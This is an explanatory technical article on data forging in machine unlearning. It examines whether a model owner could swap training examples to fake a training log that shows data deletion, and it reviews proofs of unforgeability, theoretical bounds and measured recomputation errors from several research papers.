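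Adding an example's gradient leaves a binary32 total unchanged only if the gradient is smaller than the total by a factor of roughly 17 to 34 million, depending on where the total lies between two powers of two. This must hold for every parameter, unless rounding removes the remaining difference when the update is subtracted from the weight. This is most plausible late in training, but the owner also has to forge the early steps that used the example, when its gradient is usually much larger.

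Duplicate examples avoid these difficulties. If the dataset contains a second copy of an example with the same label, both copies have the same gradient at every checkpoint. The owner can put the second copy in the first one's place in the minibatch, which keeps the order of additions the same. Every bit of the next checkpoint then matches in any number format, so no search is necessary and a verifier who requires ε = 0 will accept the result.

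Thudi and colleagues illustrate this with a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. Two friends lend the builder identical blocks, but only one goes into the castle. If the friend who lent that block asks for it back, the builder could return the spare and leave the castle alone. Thudi and colleagues ask whether a model owner who has two identical data points and must unlearn only one would be justified in leaving the model unchanged.

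Whether a duplicate is an acceptable substitute depends on why the original example must be removed. If both copies are the same photograph of the same person, a request to delete that person's data covers both, so neither can be used. Suliman and colleagues exclude this substitution by comparing examples by content in their formal definition. A minibatch counts as different only if the original contains an example that appears nowhere in the substitute, so replacing an example with its duplicate does not qualify. If two people independently supplied identical records and only one withdraws, the other copy is legitimate training data. The owner could claim that the model used only that copy, and recomputing the steps could not prove otherwise. However, the remaining copy would appear twice per epoch in the forged log, which a verifier could notice by counting how often each entry appears.

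## Can a training step be proved unforgeable?

An exact match is unlikely, but a verifier may want proof that none exists at a particular step. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that can provide this proof. If a checkpoint passes, no two different minibatches from a stated set of examples have the same gradient total at that checkpoint. All 55 checkpoints in the paper's main experiments passed. The proof assumes fixed-point arithmetic, but almost all training uses floating point.

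### Forgery as a system of equations

Take one checkpoint and the m examples from which the owner may choose a minibatch. Each example has a gradient gᵢ, a list of n numbers, one for each parameter. Let rᵢ be 1 if example i is in the original minibatch and 0 if it is not, and let r̂ᵢ do the same for the substitute. Both minibatches have the same size and learning rate, so those factors cancel, and an exact match requires equal totals:

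Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ = Σᵢ r̂ᵢgᵢ

Moving everything to one side and writing zᵢ for rᵢ − r̂ᵢ gives

Σᵢ zᵢgᵢ = 0, where every zᵢ is −1, 0 or 1

zᵢ is 1 if only the original minibatch contains example i, −1 if only the substitute contains it, and 0 if both or neither do. If the only solution has every zᵢ equal to 0, the two minibatches must be the same, so the step is unforgeable.

This is a system of n equations in m unknowns. For LeNet on MNIST, n is 61,706 and m is at most 60,000. A system with more equations than unknowns often has no solution except zero, but proving that for a particular system requires checking the actual gradients.

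Baluta and colleagues considered several tests that turned out to be impractical. Searching directly for whole-number solutions seems as hard as integer programming, for which no efficient general method is known. A forgery changes at most 2b of the zᵢ, so showing that the system has no short solution would also prove the step unforgeable. But that is a version of the shortest vector problem, which is hard enough that cryptographers base encryption on it.

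A simpler approach would be to show that the gradients are linearly independent, which means that no weighted combination of them is zero unless every weight is zero. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, multiplies and divides at every stage, and computers round the results. Baluta and colleagues also tried to turn the probabilistic argument into a proof, but they needed to know how gradients are distributed. For one LeNet parameter, the gradients across MNIST looked close to lognormal but failed a standard statistical test for that distribution.

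### A test of odd and even numbers

Fixed-point arithmetic expresses every number as a whole number of a fixed unit. With 26 binary places, the unit is 2⁻²⁶, or about 0.000000015. Adding fixed-point numbers means adding whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

A sum of whole numbers is odd if it has an odd number of odd terms, and even otherwise. Changing a term's sign does not affect this. If two different minibatches have the same total gradient, the difference between their totals is zero in every parameter, and zero is even. So for each parameter, an even number of the examples that appear in only one of the minibatches must have odd gradients.

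The theorem uses the contrapositive of this fact. Let B be a matrix with a row for each parameter and a column for each example, with 1 where the gradient is odd and 0 where it is even. If no non-empty group of columns adds up to an even number in every row, then no two different minibatches from those examples have the same gradient total. This condition is equivalent to B having full column rank modulo 2. A computer can test it exactly by Gaussian elimination, because arithmetic modulo 2 needs no rounding.

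The columns cannot be independent if they outnumber the rows, so the test works only when there are no more examples than parameters. Baluta and colleagues note that it would fail for the language model T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters and a training dataset, C4, with an estimated 365 million records.

A small example has three parameters and three training examples, with gradients (3, 2, 4), (1, 5, 2) and (2, 3, 7):

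| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 3 (odd) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |
| Parameter 2 | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) | 3 (odd) |
| Parameter 3 | 4 (even) | 2 (even) | 7 (odd) |

Suppose two minibatches have equal totals. In parameter 3, only example 3 has an odd gradient. If only one minibatch contained example 3, their totals would differ by an odd number, so either both contain it or neither does. In parameter 2, only examples 2 and 3 have odd gradients. Since the minibatches match on example 3, they must also match on example 2. In parameter 1, only examples 1 and 2 have odd gradients, so the minibatches must match on example 1 too and are therefore the same. The three possible minibatches of two examples have different totals: (4, 7, 6), (5, 5, 11) and (3, 8, 9).

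The test can fail even when no forgery exists. For example, no minibatch built from the gradient (2, 0) matches one built from (0, 2), but every entry is even, so B contains only zeros and the test is inconclusive. Dividing by 3 and comparing remainders would settle this case. Checking whether entries are odd or even is safer in a computer, though, because fixed-point numbers that grow too large wrap around at a power of two. This changes their remainders after division by 3 but not whether they are odd or even.

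*zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs that an owner has unlearned data, lets the forger submit a minibatch of a different size. The totals then have different divisors, so the equation above no longer applies. The bit test still rules out a match if no number overflows. Multiplying both averages by both minibatch sizes gives an equation with whole-number weights. If all the weights are even, halving them repeatedly leaves at least one odd. The columns for the examples with odd weights then add up to an even number in every row, which is impossible if B has full rank.

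### Results at 55 checkpoints

Baluta and colleagues used the networks and datasets from earlier forging research, and confirmed their LeNet5 code with Thudi and colleagues. They trained with minibatches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.01, then picked checkpoints at random from the first few epochs. At each checkpoint, they converted the gradients to fixed point with 26 binary places and ran the test.

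| Network and dataset | Parameters | Checkpoints proved unforgeable | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 61,706 | 25 of 25 | 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini, CIFAR10 | 1,487,370 | 25 of 25 | 21 minutes |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR10 | 5,742,986 | 5 of 5 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The times are for a machine with 80 processor cores. Slow network storage added to the figure for VGG-mini.

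Each test used the images from 400 minibatches, the number of candidates that Thudi and colleagues compared in their search. These 25,600 images are fewer than half of MNIST's 60,000, but the test covers every way to choose 64 of the 25,600, about 2⁶⁴¹ minibatches.

The result also held for larger sets. All 25 LeNet5 checkpoints and all five of the ResNet-mini checkpoints tested were unforgeable with 600 minibatches' worth of images, and again with 800. For LeNet5, 800 minibatches contain 51,200 of the 60,000 images. Widening the approximate search from 400 to 800 candidates reduced the average forging error for LeNet5 only from 0.0094 to 0.0091.

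Full rank is expected if the last bits of the gradients behave like independent random bits. With 61,706 rows and 25,600 columns of such bits, the probability that some group of columns adds up to an even number in every row is below 2⁻³⁶¹⁰⁶. Real gradient bits are not independent and random, so the test has to check them. Two copies of the same example would have identical columns, and the test would correctly fail.

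Coarser units leave less information in the last bit. Baluta and colleagues repeated the test on five LeNet5 checkpoints with between 1 and 24 binary places, where full rank is 25,600:

| Binary places | Size of the unit | Lowest and highest rank | Checkpoints proved unforgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2,542 to 6,794 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 19,417 to 25,342 | 0 of 5 |
| 13 | 0.0001 | 23,991 to 25,594 | 0 of 5 |
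| 14 | 0.00006 | 24,852 to 25,600 | 1 of 5 |
| 17 | 0.000008 | 25,575 to 25,600 | 2 of 5 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 25,598 to 25,600 | 4 of 5 |
| 21 | 0.0000005 | 25,600 | 5 of 5 |

With one binary place, any gradient smaller than 0.5 becomes zero. Because zero is even, much of the matrix is blank. All five checkpoints also passed with 22, 23 and 24 places.

A checkpoint that narrowly fails the rank test leaves only a few groups of examples to check. At 20 binary places, the one checkpoint that failed had a rank of 25,598, two short of full, so just three non-empty groups of columns add up to even numbers in every row. In any forgery from this set, the examples that the two minibatches do not share must form one of those three groups. Two minibatches of 64 can differ in at most 128 examples, so a verifier could discard any larger group and check the others directly.

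The test requires too much computation to be used freely on large datasets. In the worst case the number of operations grows in proportion to nm², so doubling m, the number of examples, quadruples the work. The LeNet5 times fit this, rising from 23 seconds with 25,600 images to 92 seconds with 51,200. Baluta and colleagues cite a faster algorithm that took 520 minutes on 64 cores for a matrix with a million rows and a million columns. If its running time grew with the cube of the matrix's width, a matrix with a billion rows and a billion columns would take the same machine about a million years. The verifier also needs a separate gradient for every example at every checkpoint tested. For a whole dataset, that is about as much gradient computation per checkpoint as an epoch of training.

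### What changes in floating point

The networks all trained in floating point, not fixed point. The training software, PyTorch, computed the gradients as 64-bit numbers, and Baluta and colleagues cut them to 26 binary places for the test. The proof therefore covers only the shortened gradients, whose totals can differ even when the totals of the full gradients match. For example, 0.5 + 0.5 equals 1 + 0, but dropping the fractions before adding gives 0 and 1. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded digits could carry into the ones they kept. They expect such carries to scramble the last bits further and leave the rank full, which is plausible but unproven.

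The theorem covers only fixed-point arithmetic because a floating-point total depends on the order of addition. In the paper's experiment, adding the gradients of one minibatch of 1,024 examples in 1,000 random orders gave 1,000 different totals at every epoch tested. An exact match in floating point is still well defined if the log records the order and the verifier's machine follows it, but the theorem does not apply to that case.

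The proof has another gap between the gradient total and the checkpoint. It cancels the learning rate η and minibatch size b from both sides of the equation, which is valid in exact arithmetic, but a computer has to multiply the total by η/b and round the result. With η = 0.01 and b = 64, the multiplier is 1/6,400, so two totals that differ by one unit in the 26th binary place produce weight changes that differ by only about 2 × 10⁻¹².

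The 64-bit format can represent a difference that small in a weight around 0.1, but binary32 cannot, because its neighboring numbers there are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart. In binary32, totals could differ by up to about 0.00005 in a parameter and still produce the same weight. That difference is close to the unit with 14 binary places, and only one of the five LeNet5 checkpoints passed with that unit.

For a typical binary32 log, the theorem proves that the shortened gradients have different totals, but not that the stored checkpoints must differ. The checkpoints would have to match in every parameter at once, which is very unlikely according to the earlier estimates. An owner could close this second gap by recording the gradient total in the log, with enough digits to tell the totals apart.

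### How one step can protect a whole log

To fake the image's deletion in the ten-epoch run described earlier, the owner must forge all ten steps that used it. If the owner can draw substitutes only from the tested set and even one of those steps is unforgeable, exact recomputation can expose the fraud.

Baluta and colleagues conclude more broadly that a log with one unforgeable step is unforgeable as a whole. That is true only for claims that require changing that step. If its minibatch contains 100 images, the proof protects those 100. An owner who wants to remove one of the other 59,900 from the log can leave that step unchanged and forge the steps that used the unwanted image. If training uses an example only once, its protection depends entirely on whether the step that used it can be forged.

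A verifier who receives a forged log does not know which ten steps to examine, because the owner has removed the disputed image from all of them. The test can still help if the verifier includes that image among the candidates in the matrix. If the matrix has full rank and the listed minibatch reproduces the next checkpoint exactly, then, subject to the rounding gaps, no other minibatch from the tested set could have done so, including any that contains the disputed image. If the verifier leaves the image out of the matrix, the test does not rule out minibatches that contain it.

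This shows that the owner did not use the image at that step. To show that the owner did not use it in an epoch, the verifier has to test every step in that epoch. If LeNet5's running time keeps growing with the square of the number of images, testing one step on all of MNIST would take about two minutes, and testing the 600 steps of an epoch would take about 21 hours. Testing one epoch is enough only if the verifier can assume that training used every image once per epoch. Otherwise the verifier has to test the whole run.

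The argument also requires a checkpoint after every step. In binary32, VGG-mini's parameters take up about 23 megabytes, so an epoch of 782 steps on CIFAR10 would produce 18 gigabytes of checkpoints. Baluta and colleagues note that developers commonly save a checkpoint only every 100 or 1,000 steps. When they do, a theorem about single steps does not rule out an owner choosing a sequence of substitutes between two saved checkpoints. The verifier also needs the training data, which may be private.

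### Forgeries that the theorem does not rule out

The proof covers only the examples in the matrix. Suliman and colleagues criticize this restriction because a forger might find or construct a suitable example outside the dataset. Baluta and colleagues accept the restriction and assume that the owner has already released the dataset and the training log, so only the choice of minibatches can change.

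The owner's freedom to forge therefore depends on what it published at release. Suppose a company trained a model on a photographer's picture, then released the checkpoints and the dataset without that picture. If the photographer later sues, the company has to explain those checkpoints using that dataset. A company that released only the final model has much more freedom, because it can look for different starting parameters, checkpoints, settings and data that lead to the same model.

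Even if every step in a log is unforgeable, a different log could pass through other checkpoints and end at the same final parameters. Suliman and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can construct such a log from valid examples and honest updates. Existing attacks on training logs rely on gradients close to zero, or on learning rates so small that any data would pass within the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues report that attempts to reach a chosen model by reordering ordinary minibatches were unlikely to succeed.

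In a talk, Baluta presented the work as the first provable answer to whether a court could use an algorithm to settle copyright disputes over training data beyond reasonable doubt. The test can supply part of that answer. To rely on it, a court would need the company to have committed to the dataset and a complete log before the dispute arose. The court would also have to accept only exact recomputation, as Baluta and colleagues recommend.

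### How later papers describe the result

Dixit and colleagues correctly report that Baluta and colleagues use a fixed-point model and find exact forging unrealistic. But Dixit and colleagues merge two separate findings when they explain that small floating-point errors grow during training and make precise replication infeasible. The theorem concerns a single training step, so errors cannot build up over many steps, and its proof depends only on whether the last bits are odd or even. In a separate experiment, Baluta and colleagues continued training from nearly identical checkpoints and found that the resulting models diverged. They use this result to argue against accepting approximate matches.

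The bit test works at any single checkpoint, so a verifier who starts each check from a logged checkpoint can use it. Such a verifier could not use the theorem if it depended on growing errors. *zkUnlearner* describes the theorem more accurately, as a fast test of whether a system of equations has a nonzero solution. The paper leaves the probability of approximate forging to future research.

Thudi and colleagues suggested that forging could be exact when they remarked that arbitrarily similar parameters become identical in finite storage. But Baluta and colleagues, using the same networks and datasets, found that checkpoints the earlier method counts as forgeable were provably unforgeable under the exact definition. Other papers still treat exact forging as established. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines forging as producing identical training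 trajectories, presents as a theorem that a forging adversary exists, and concludes that even claims of exact unlearning are falsifiable.

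## Can examples from outside the dataset match exactly?

An owner who has not published the training data can look for substitutes anywhere, including among artificial images, which the bit test does not cover. Suliman and colleagues therefore studied the gradient equations. They proved that, in fully connected networks, no two different examples have the same gradient, but a group of examples can exactly match another group's gradient if pixels may take any real value. It is not yet known whether a group of valid images can also match exactly.

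### Replacing one example

In a fully connected network, the gradient of a single example is usually enough to reconstruct the example. Each first-layer unit multiplies the pixels by its weights, adds the results and then adds a constant called its bias. The unit's error signal is the rate at which the loss grows with this total. The gradient for the bias equals the error signal, and the gradient for the weight attached to a pixel equals the error signal times the pixel's value. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient therefore gives the pixel's value. If the bias has gradient 0.2 and the weight has gradient 0.1, the pixel's value is 0.5.

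The last layer's bias gradients reveal the label. Each entry is the predicted probability for a class minus its label value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so only the correct class has a negative entry.

Two examples with the same gradient must therefore have the same pixels and the same label (Proposition 1 of Suliman and colleagues). This holds for every real-valued input, so inventing images doesn't help a forger. The label must be valid, however. Suppose a two-class model predicts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the correct label is (1, 0). The bias gradients are −0.3 and 0.3. The same image with the invalid label (1.7, 0.3) has the same gradient, because the formula multiplies the predictions by the sum of the label's entries, which is now 2.

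Suliman and colleagues state the proposition for a minibatch of one, but it also applies when a forger replaces one example in a larger minibatch, because the gradients of the unchanged examples cancel. Swapping only the deleted example, the least computationally demanding form of forging, therefore cannot be exact in a fully connected network, wherever the substitute comes from. Rounding could still hide a tiny difference, but only if it did so in every parameter.

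The proof has a gap because it assumes that at least one first-layer error signal is non-zero. If the network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals, an image might leave all of them inactive. Every first-layer gradient is then zero, and the network's output depends only on its later parameters. Any other image that has the same label and also leaves all the units inactive is an exact match. If each unit were inactive for half of all images, independently of the others, all the units would be inactive for one image in 256 with eight units, but for only one in 2¹⁰⁰ with a hundred. The gap does not affect logistic regression, which has no hidden units.

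This result depends on the biases. The one-parameter model from earlier has no bias, which is why the examples (x = 2, y = 1) and (x = 1, y = −1) could share the gradient 2. If the model also had a bias, starting at zero, the bias gradients would be 1 and 2, and the match would fail. Dixit and colleagues observe more generally that in linear regression without a bias, each example has a curve of exact matches, and that once a bias is added, an example with a nonzero gradient matches only itself.

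### Replacing several examples together

With a batch of b examples, the gradient for a first-layer weight is the average of b products, each a pixel value times an error signal. Many sets of pixels can give the same average, so the average doesn't determine the individual examples.

Proposition 2 of Suliman and colleagues gives a condition under which infinitely many real-valued substitutes exist:

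db > d₁(d + b)

The proof keeps the labels and alters the images. A minibatch of b images with d pixels each has db pixel values to adjust. If the first hidden layer has d₁ units, keeping every unit's total the same for every image imposes d₁b conditions and ensures that the rest of the network behaves exactly as before. The changes must also cancel in the average gradient for every first-layer weight, which imposes another d₁d conditions. When the pixel values outnumber the conditions, some non-zero change satisfies them all, and so does any multiple of it.

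For MNIST's 784-pixel images, a network with 8 hidden units and a minibatch of 32 has 25,088 pixel values and only 6,528 conditions, so substitutes exist. With 100 hidden units, the pixel values outnumber the conditions only if the minibatch has at least 115 images. If the first layer has at least as many units as the image has pixels, the conditions outnumber the pixel values at any minibatch size.

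Suliman's doctoral thesis, *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems* (2026), includes the same research and describes the inequality as a worst case, since some conditions may repeat others. In fact, d₁² of them always do, so there are at least (d − d₁)(b − d₁) independent ways to change the images whenever d and b are both larger than d₁. For 100 hidden units, a minibatch of 101 is therefore enough.

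| Units in first hidden layer | Smallest minibatch by the published condition | Smallest minibatch without the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 115 | 101 |
| 300 | 486 | 301 |
| 500 | 1,381 | 501 |
| 784 or more | none | none |

Exact forging might still be possible for a network outside these limits, because the proof considers only substitutes that keep the labels and the first-layer totals. With the substitutes it does consider, the forger must alter more than d₁ images at once, unless the error signals of the altered images are linearly dependent. To remove one photograph from a minibatch used to train a network with 100 hidden units, the forger would usually have to alter at least 100 other images too.

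Proposition 3 covers single-layer networks, which are equivalent to logistic regression. Infinitely many real-valued substitutes exist if the minibatch size b is larger than the rank of the gradient. The rank is the number of independent columns when the gradient is written as a table with one row per pixel and one column per class. Each example's errors sum to zero across the classes, so with ten classes the rank is at most nine, and a minibatch of ten is enough. The substitutes may have different labels from the originals, but the labels can also be arbitrary real numbers.

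None of the propositions covers convolutional networks such as LeNet, which most of the forging experiments used, but a count of equations and unknowns suggests that these networks have real-valued matches too. When a forger can adjust more values than there are equations to satisfy, and already has one solution in the original minibatch, other solutions ordinarily lie close by. LeNet has 61,706 parameters, each of which gives one equation, and 79 MNIST images have 61,936 pixel values to adjust.

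Suliman and colleagues also produced such matches. For a network with 8 hidden units and a minibatch of 32 MNIST images, their substitute had a forging error of about 10⁻⁷. Their errors for single-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 were of the same order, by their account five orders of magnitude below those of existing attacks. The errors would be zero in exact arithmetic, but computing the images and their gradients in floating point leaves about 10⁻⁷, so a verifier who required ε = 0 would still reject the log.

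### The obstacle of valid pixels

The substitutes have real-valued pixels, some of which may be negative or brighter than white. A verifier who checks that every example is valid can reject them without computing a gradient.

Rounding each pixel to the nearest gray level would break the match. In the network with 8 hidden units, if the error signals are around 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, rounding the pixels of 32 images would move the next checkpoint by roughly 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the error of the unrounded substitute. This estimate does not include the effect of pixels that fall outside the permitted range.

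A small linear model shows why whole numbers make the problem harder. Suppose it has two-pixel images and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Both weights are 1. The minibatch contains the image (100, 50) with label 148 and the image (60, 40) with label 99. The predictions are 150 and 100, so the errors are 2 and 1, and the gradients add up to

2 · (100, 50) + 1 · (60, 40) = (260, 140)

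Now replace the images with (101, 49) and (58, 42) and keep the labels. The predictions and errors stay the same, and the total is

2 · (101, 49) + 1 · (58, 42) = (260, 140)

This is an exact match with valid pixels, but it depends on the weights being equal, which allows one pixel to rise by 1 while the other falls by 1. If the weights were 0.3701 and 0.6113, the smallest whole-number change that kept a prediction the same would raise the first pixel by 6,113 and lower the second by 3,701, which is impossible when pixels range from 0 to 255. An image with 784 pixels offers many more combinations, and some may work, but the forger has to find changes that keep every first-layer total the same for every image and cancel across the minibatch.

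Logistic regression often starts with all its weights at zero, and in that case different valid images can produce exactly the same first step. The model initially gives every class the same probability for every image, so the gradient depends only on the labels and on the summed pixels of each class. Raising a pixel by ten gray levels in one picture of a three and lowering the same pixel by ten in another leaves the gradient unchanged. After the first step, the predictions differ between images and this method no longer works. Exact forging with valid examples is therefore feasible for at least some steps of some models.

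Exhaustive searches by Suliman and colleagues on four-pixel images offer some evidence about less convenient weights. They completed 14 searches and found no match. With three classes, logistic regression has real-valued matches for any minibatch of three or more examples. Four of the completed searches used minibatches that large, so real-valued matches existed, but none was valid. Those four allowed only two or three gray levels per pixel, which left little room for adjustment. Another 11 cases had too many minibatches to search.

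A forger could also start from arbitrary images and adjust their pixels step by step to bring their gradients closer to the target. Researchers use this method to reconstruct private images from the gradients that participants share in federated learning, where many devices train one model together. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*, Suliman and others applied simple methods of this kind to forging, but the errors remained high, so they turned to the algebraic approach.

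### Is it a hard problem?

Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid solutions, and they conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible. They do not prove this, and their paper contains no reduction, which is the usual way to prove that a problem is hard. A reduction shows that anyone who could solve the problem efficiently could also solve another problem that researchers already believe to be hard.

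If the labels and first-layer totals stay fixed, a forger must find whole numbers within fixed limits that satisfy a set of linear equations. This is an integer programming problem, and integer programming is hard in general. Baluta and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they looked for forgeries within a dataset. But this doesn't prove that forging is hard, because many easy problems, including many sudokus, are also integer programming problems. A proof would need a reduction that turns any instance of a known hard problem into a training step to forge.

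Even a reduction would prove only that some steps are hard to forge. An auditor needs to know whether a particular step is hard to forge, and the example of zero weights shows that difficulty can vary between steps of the same model. Equations with many spare unknowns can also be easier to satisfy than equations with few, and a minibatch of 100 MNIST images has 78,400 pixels to adjust.

The thesis is inconsistent about how much the theory establishes. In the conclusion, Suliman writes that there is strong theoretical evidence that undetectable forging is computationally infeasible. In the chapter on forging, Suliman writes that it is unresolved whether changes that keep the images valid even exist, including for relatively simple linear models. The chapter's more cautious claim fits the proofs better.

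Even an owner who found valid substitutes would need new ones for every epoch. With 100 hidden units, ten epochs would usually require more than a thousand invented images. Each would appear in the log only once, so a verifier could find them by counting how often each image appears.

### How much of the input space matches

Dixit and colleagues bound the volume of the set of possible substitutes for a target example. This set, which they call the ε-forging set, contains every input whose gradient for a given model is within a distance ε of the target's gradient.

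Their ε differs from the verifier's tolerance, which limits the distance between checkpoints. If a forger swaps one example in a minibatch of 100 and the learning rate is 0.01, a gradient difference of 0.0001 between the two examples produces a forging error of 10⁻⁸.

In linear regression without a bias, an example's gradient is its image multiplied by its prediction error, so the gradient points along the image. A substitute image must therefore point in nearly the same direction as the original. If A is the length of the original gradient, the sine of the angle between the two images can be at most ε/A. When ε/A is 0.01, the angle can be at most 0.57 degrees, and very few directions in 784 dimensions are that close to a given one. The substitute's label must also fall in an interval no wider than 2ε divided by the length of the substitute image.

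Dixit and colleagues measure the set within a cylinder, in which the image has length at most R and the label lies between −R and R. The share of the cylinder that matches is at most

(d / (d − 1)) · ε / R²

for any ε. When ε is small compared with A, they prove a much stronger bound that shrinks in proportion to ε^d. For an MNIST-sized image with ε/A = 0.01, the share is below 10⁻¹⁴²⁰, and making ε ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of 10⁷⁸⁴.

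The stronger bound depends on A, which falls as the model learns an example. If A drops below ε, images in every direction become candidates and only the weaker bound applies. This is consistent with Suliman and colleagues' finding that search-based attacks work best on examples with small gradients.

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units behaves similarly, provided the target's gradients are not zero. The bound again shrinks in proportion to ε^d, but Dixit and colleagues also multiply it by the number of possible patterns of active and inactive units, and divide it by the smallest non-zero output weight raised to the power d. If that weight is 0.01 and d is 784, the division increases the bound by a factor of 10¹⁵⁶⁸, which cancels the effect of making ε a hundred times smaller.

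### The general bound

The bound of Dixit and colleagues given earlier, a constant times ε^((d−r)/2) for inputs with d values, holds for smooth loss functions in general. Moving the input slightly in some directions may hardly change the gradient. The number r is an upper limit, throughout the region under study, on how many independent directions change the gradient at a rate below some fixed γ.

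The exponent comes from dividing the forging set into small balls:

- Each ball has a radius proportional to √ε, which is small enough for the gradient to change almost linearly inside it.
- In the d − r responsive directions, matching inputs inside a ball must lie within a distance proportional to ε. In the other r directions they can lie anywhere in the ball. Their volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d−r) · ε^(r/2).
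- Covering the region takes a number of balls proportional to ε^(−d/2).
- Multiplying the volume per ball by the number of balls gives ε^((d−r)/2).

The argument allows every ball to contain matching inputs, although most may contain none. The result is much weaker than the one from the direct analysis of linear regression, where the exponent was d. Dixit and colleagues accept this weaker result in exchange for generality.

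The bound's strength for a neural network depends on r, which the paper calculates only for linear regression. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions, it shows only that at least one direction is responsive. That guarantees an exponent of 1/2, so making ε a hundred times smaller would reduce the bound only tenfold. A network with more parameters than input values could have an r as low as zero, but someone would have to measure it to find out. The paper checks the smoothness assumption for deep networks with leaky ReLU units, which let a fraction of a negative total through, but not for those with ordinary ReLU units.

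The constant in front also matters. It depends on γ and on L, a limit on how abruptly the response can vary from one input to the next. If both are 1 and r is small, the bound for a 784-pixel image drops below the volume of the whole region only when the gradients agree to within about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a minibatch of 100, this corresponds to a forging error of about 8 × 10⁻⁹. At looser tolerances, the bound would be uninformative. Dixit and colleagues note that for a fixed ε the bound grows without limit as d increases.

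They extend the result to minibatches in which the forger replaces m examples. The forger can choose md values, and the exponent becomes (md − r)/2, where r is counted across all m examples. If md is larger than the number of parameters n, at least md − n directions leave the gradient nearly unchanged, so the exponent is at most n/2. If we know r only for a single example, the exponent that follows is the same for any m, so replacing more examples does not necessarily strengthen the guarantee.

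A larger minibatch size b weakens the bound because averaging divides each example's gradient by b. If the forger replaces one example, every input in the region eventually qualifies as b grows.

### The odds of drawing a match

The odds of finding a match depend on how common different images are, as well as on volume. Dixit and colleagues convert their volume bounds into probabilities by assuming that the data have a smooth probability density and that extreme inputs are very rare. The chance that a random example falls in the ε-forging set is then at most a constant times the volume bound, plus the chance that it falls outside the region they analyzed.

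That second term does not depend on ε, so for a fixed region the bound stops shrinking at some point, however strict the match. A larger region reduces the leftover chance but can increase the constants.

Digital images also have no smooth density, because they take a finite number of values. If a dataset contains a duplicate of the target, a random draw has a positive chance of matching it exactly. Real photographs are also concentrated in a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. For example, two pictures of the same digit are far more alike than two random patterns. Dixit and colleagues leave for future work the case where data lie on a curved surface within the larger space.

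### Rare matches can be easy to find

The results of Dixit and colleagues limit a forger who draws random examples and hopes for a match, but they don't apply in the same way to a forger who solves equations to find one. Dixit and colleagues describe the results more broadly, as evidence that forging is fundamentally limited.

A plane has zero volume, so a random point in space has probability zero of landing on it, but it is easy to find a point on the plane x + y + z = 10 by choosing x and y and calculating z. Exact matches in linear regression without a bias are just as easy to find. In the one-parameter model at w = 1, an example has gradient 2 whenever y = x − 2/x. Choosing x = 4 gives y = 3.5, and any other non-zero x also works, although the set of all these examples has zero area. Dixit and colleagues suggest that data constructed this way would look atypical enough for statistical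 tests to detect.

A set can also have a tiny volume and still give a forger many options. If an owner replaced 100 images in a LeNet minibatch, their 78,400 pixel values would have to satisfy 61,706 equations. With real-valued pixels, the exact matches would ordinarily form a family with at least 16,694 independent directions of movement but zero volume in the 78,400-dimensional pixel space.

Volume is even less informative about how many valid images a forging set contains. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST-sized images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, but they are isolated points with a total volume of zero, so a forging set of zero volume could contain all of them or none. A region that held only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of these images would still contain about 10⁸⁸⁸ of them.

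A proof that no valid image matches exactly must work with the pixel values themselves. The bit test does this, but it would need a network with at least 10¹⁸⁸⁸ parameters to cover every valid image.

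## Are real forgeries as small as ordinary recomputation error?

Real forgeries usually have larger errors than ordinary recomputation. No proof rules out every exact forgery, but the forgeries that researchers have produced from valid examples are approximate, so an owner who submits one has to pass its error off as rounding. Suliman and colleagues (USENIX Security, August 2025) measured forging errors and honest recomputation errors on the same models. Most forgeries missed the logged checkpoint by at least ten times the honest error, and many by thousands of times. Forging errors came closest to honest errors when the model was trained in bfloat16 and the forger had to replace only one example.

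### How far apart honest recomputations are

Suliman and colleagues trained four networks: a small fully connected one for census records (the Adult dataset), LeNet for handwritten digits, a transformer for film reviews (IMDB) and the VGG-mini image classifier. They used a learning rate of 0.01 and saved a checkpoint after every step. They then recomputed each step ten times and kept the largest l2 distance from the logged checkpoint. Using the largest distance favors the forger, although ten attempts could still miss a rare larger error.

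Even on a single GPU, the repeats gave slightly different results because of auto-tuning, which times the available routines, or kernels, for an operation and picks the fastest. The timings depend partly on what else the machine is doing, so when two kernels are about equally fast, the choice can change from run to run.

The table gives the largest recomputation errors. The last two columns are for mixed precision, where much of the arithmetic is in a 16-bit format. Float16 has an 11-bit significand, three bits longer than bfloat16's.

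| Network and dataset | Parameters | binary32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Adult | 1,601 | below 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | about 10⁻⁸ (minibatch of 100) | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, IMDB | 657,758 | up to 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR10 | 5,742,986 | below 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

These distances are tiny in binary32. Neighboring numbers around 0.05 are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so if LeNet's weights are around that size, an error of 10⁻⁸ means only about seven of its 61,706 weights shifted to a neighboring value.

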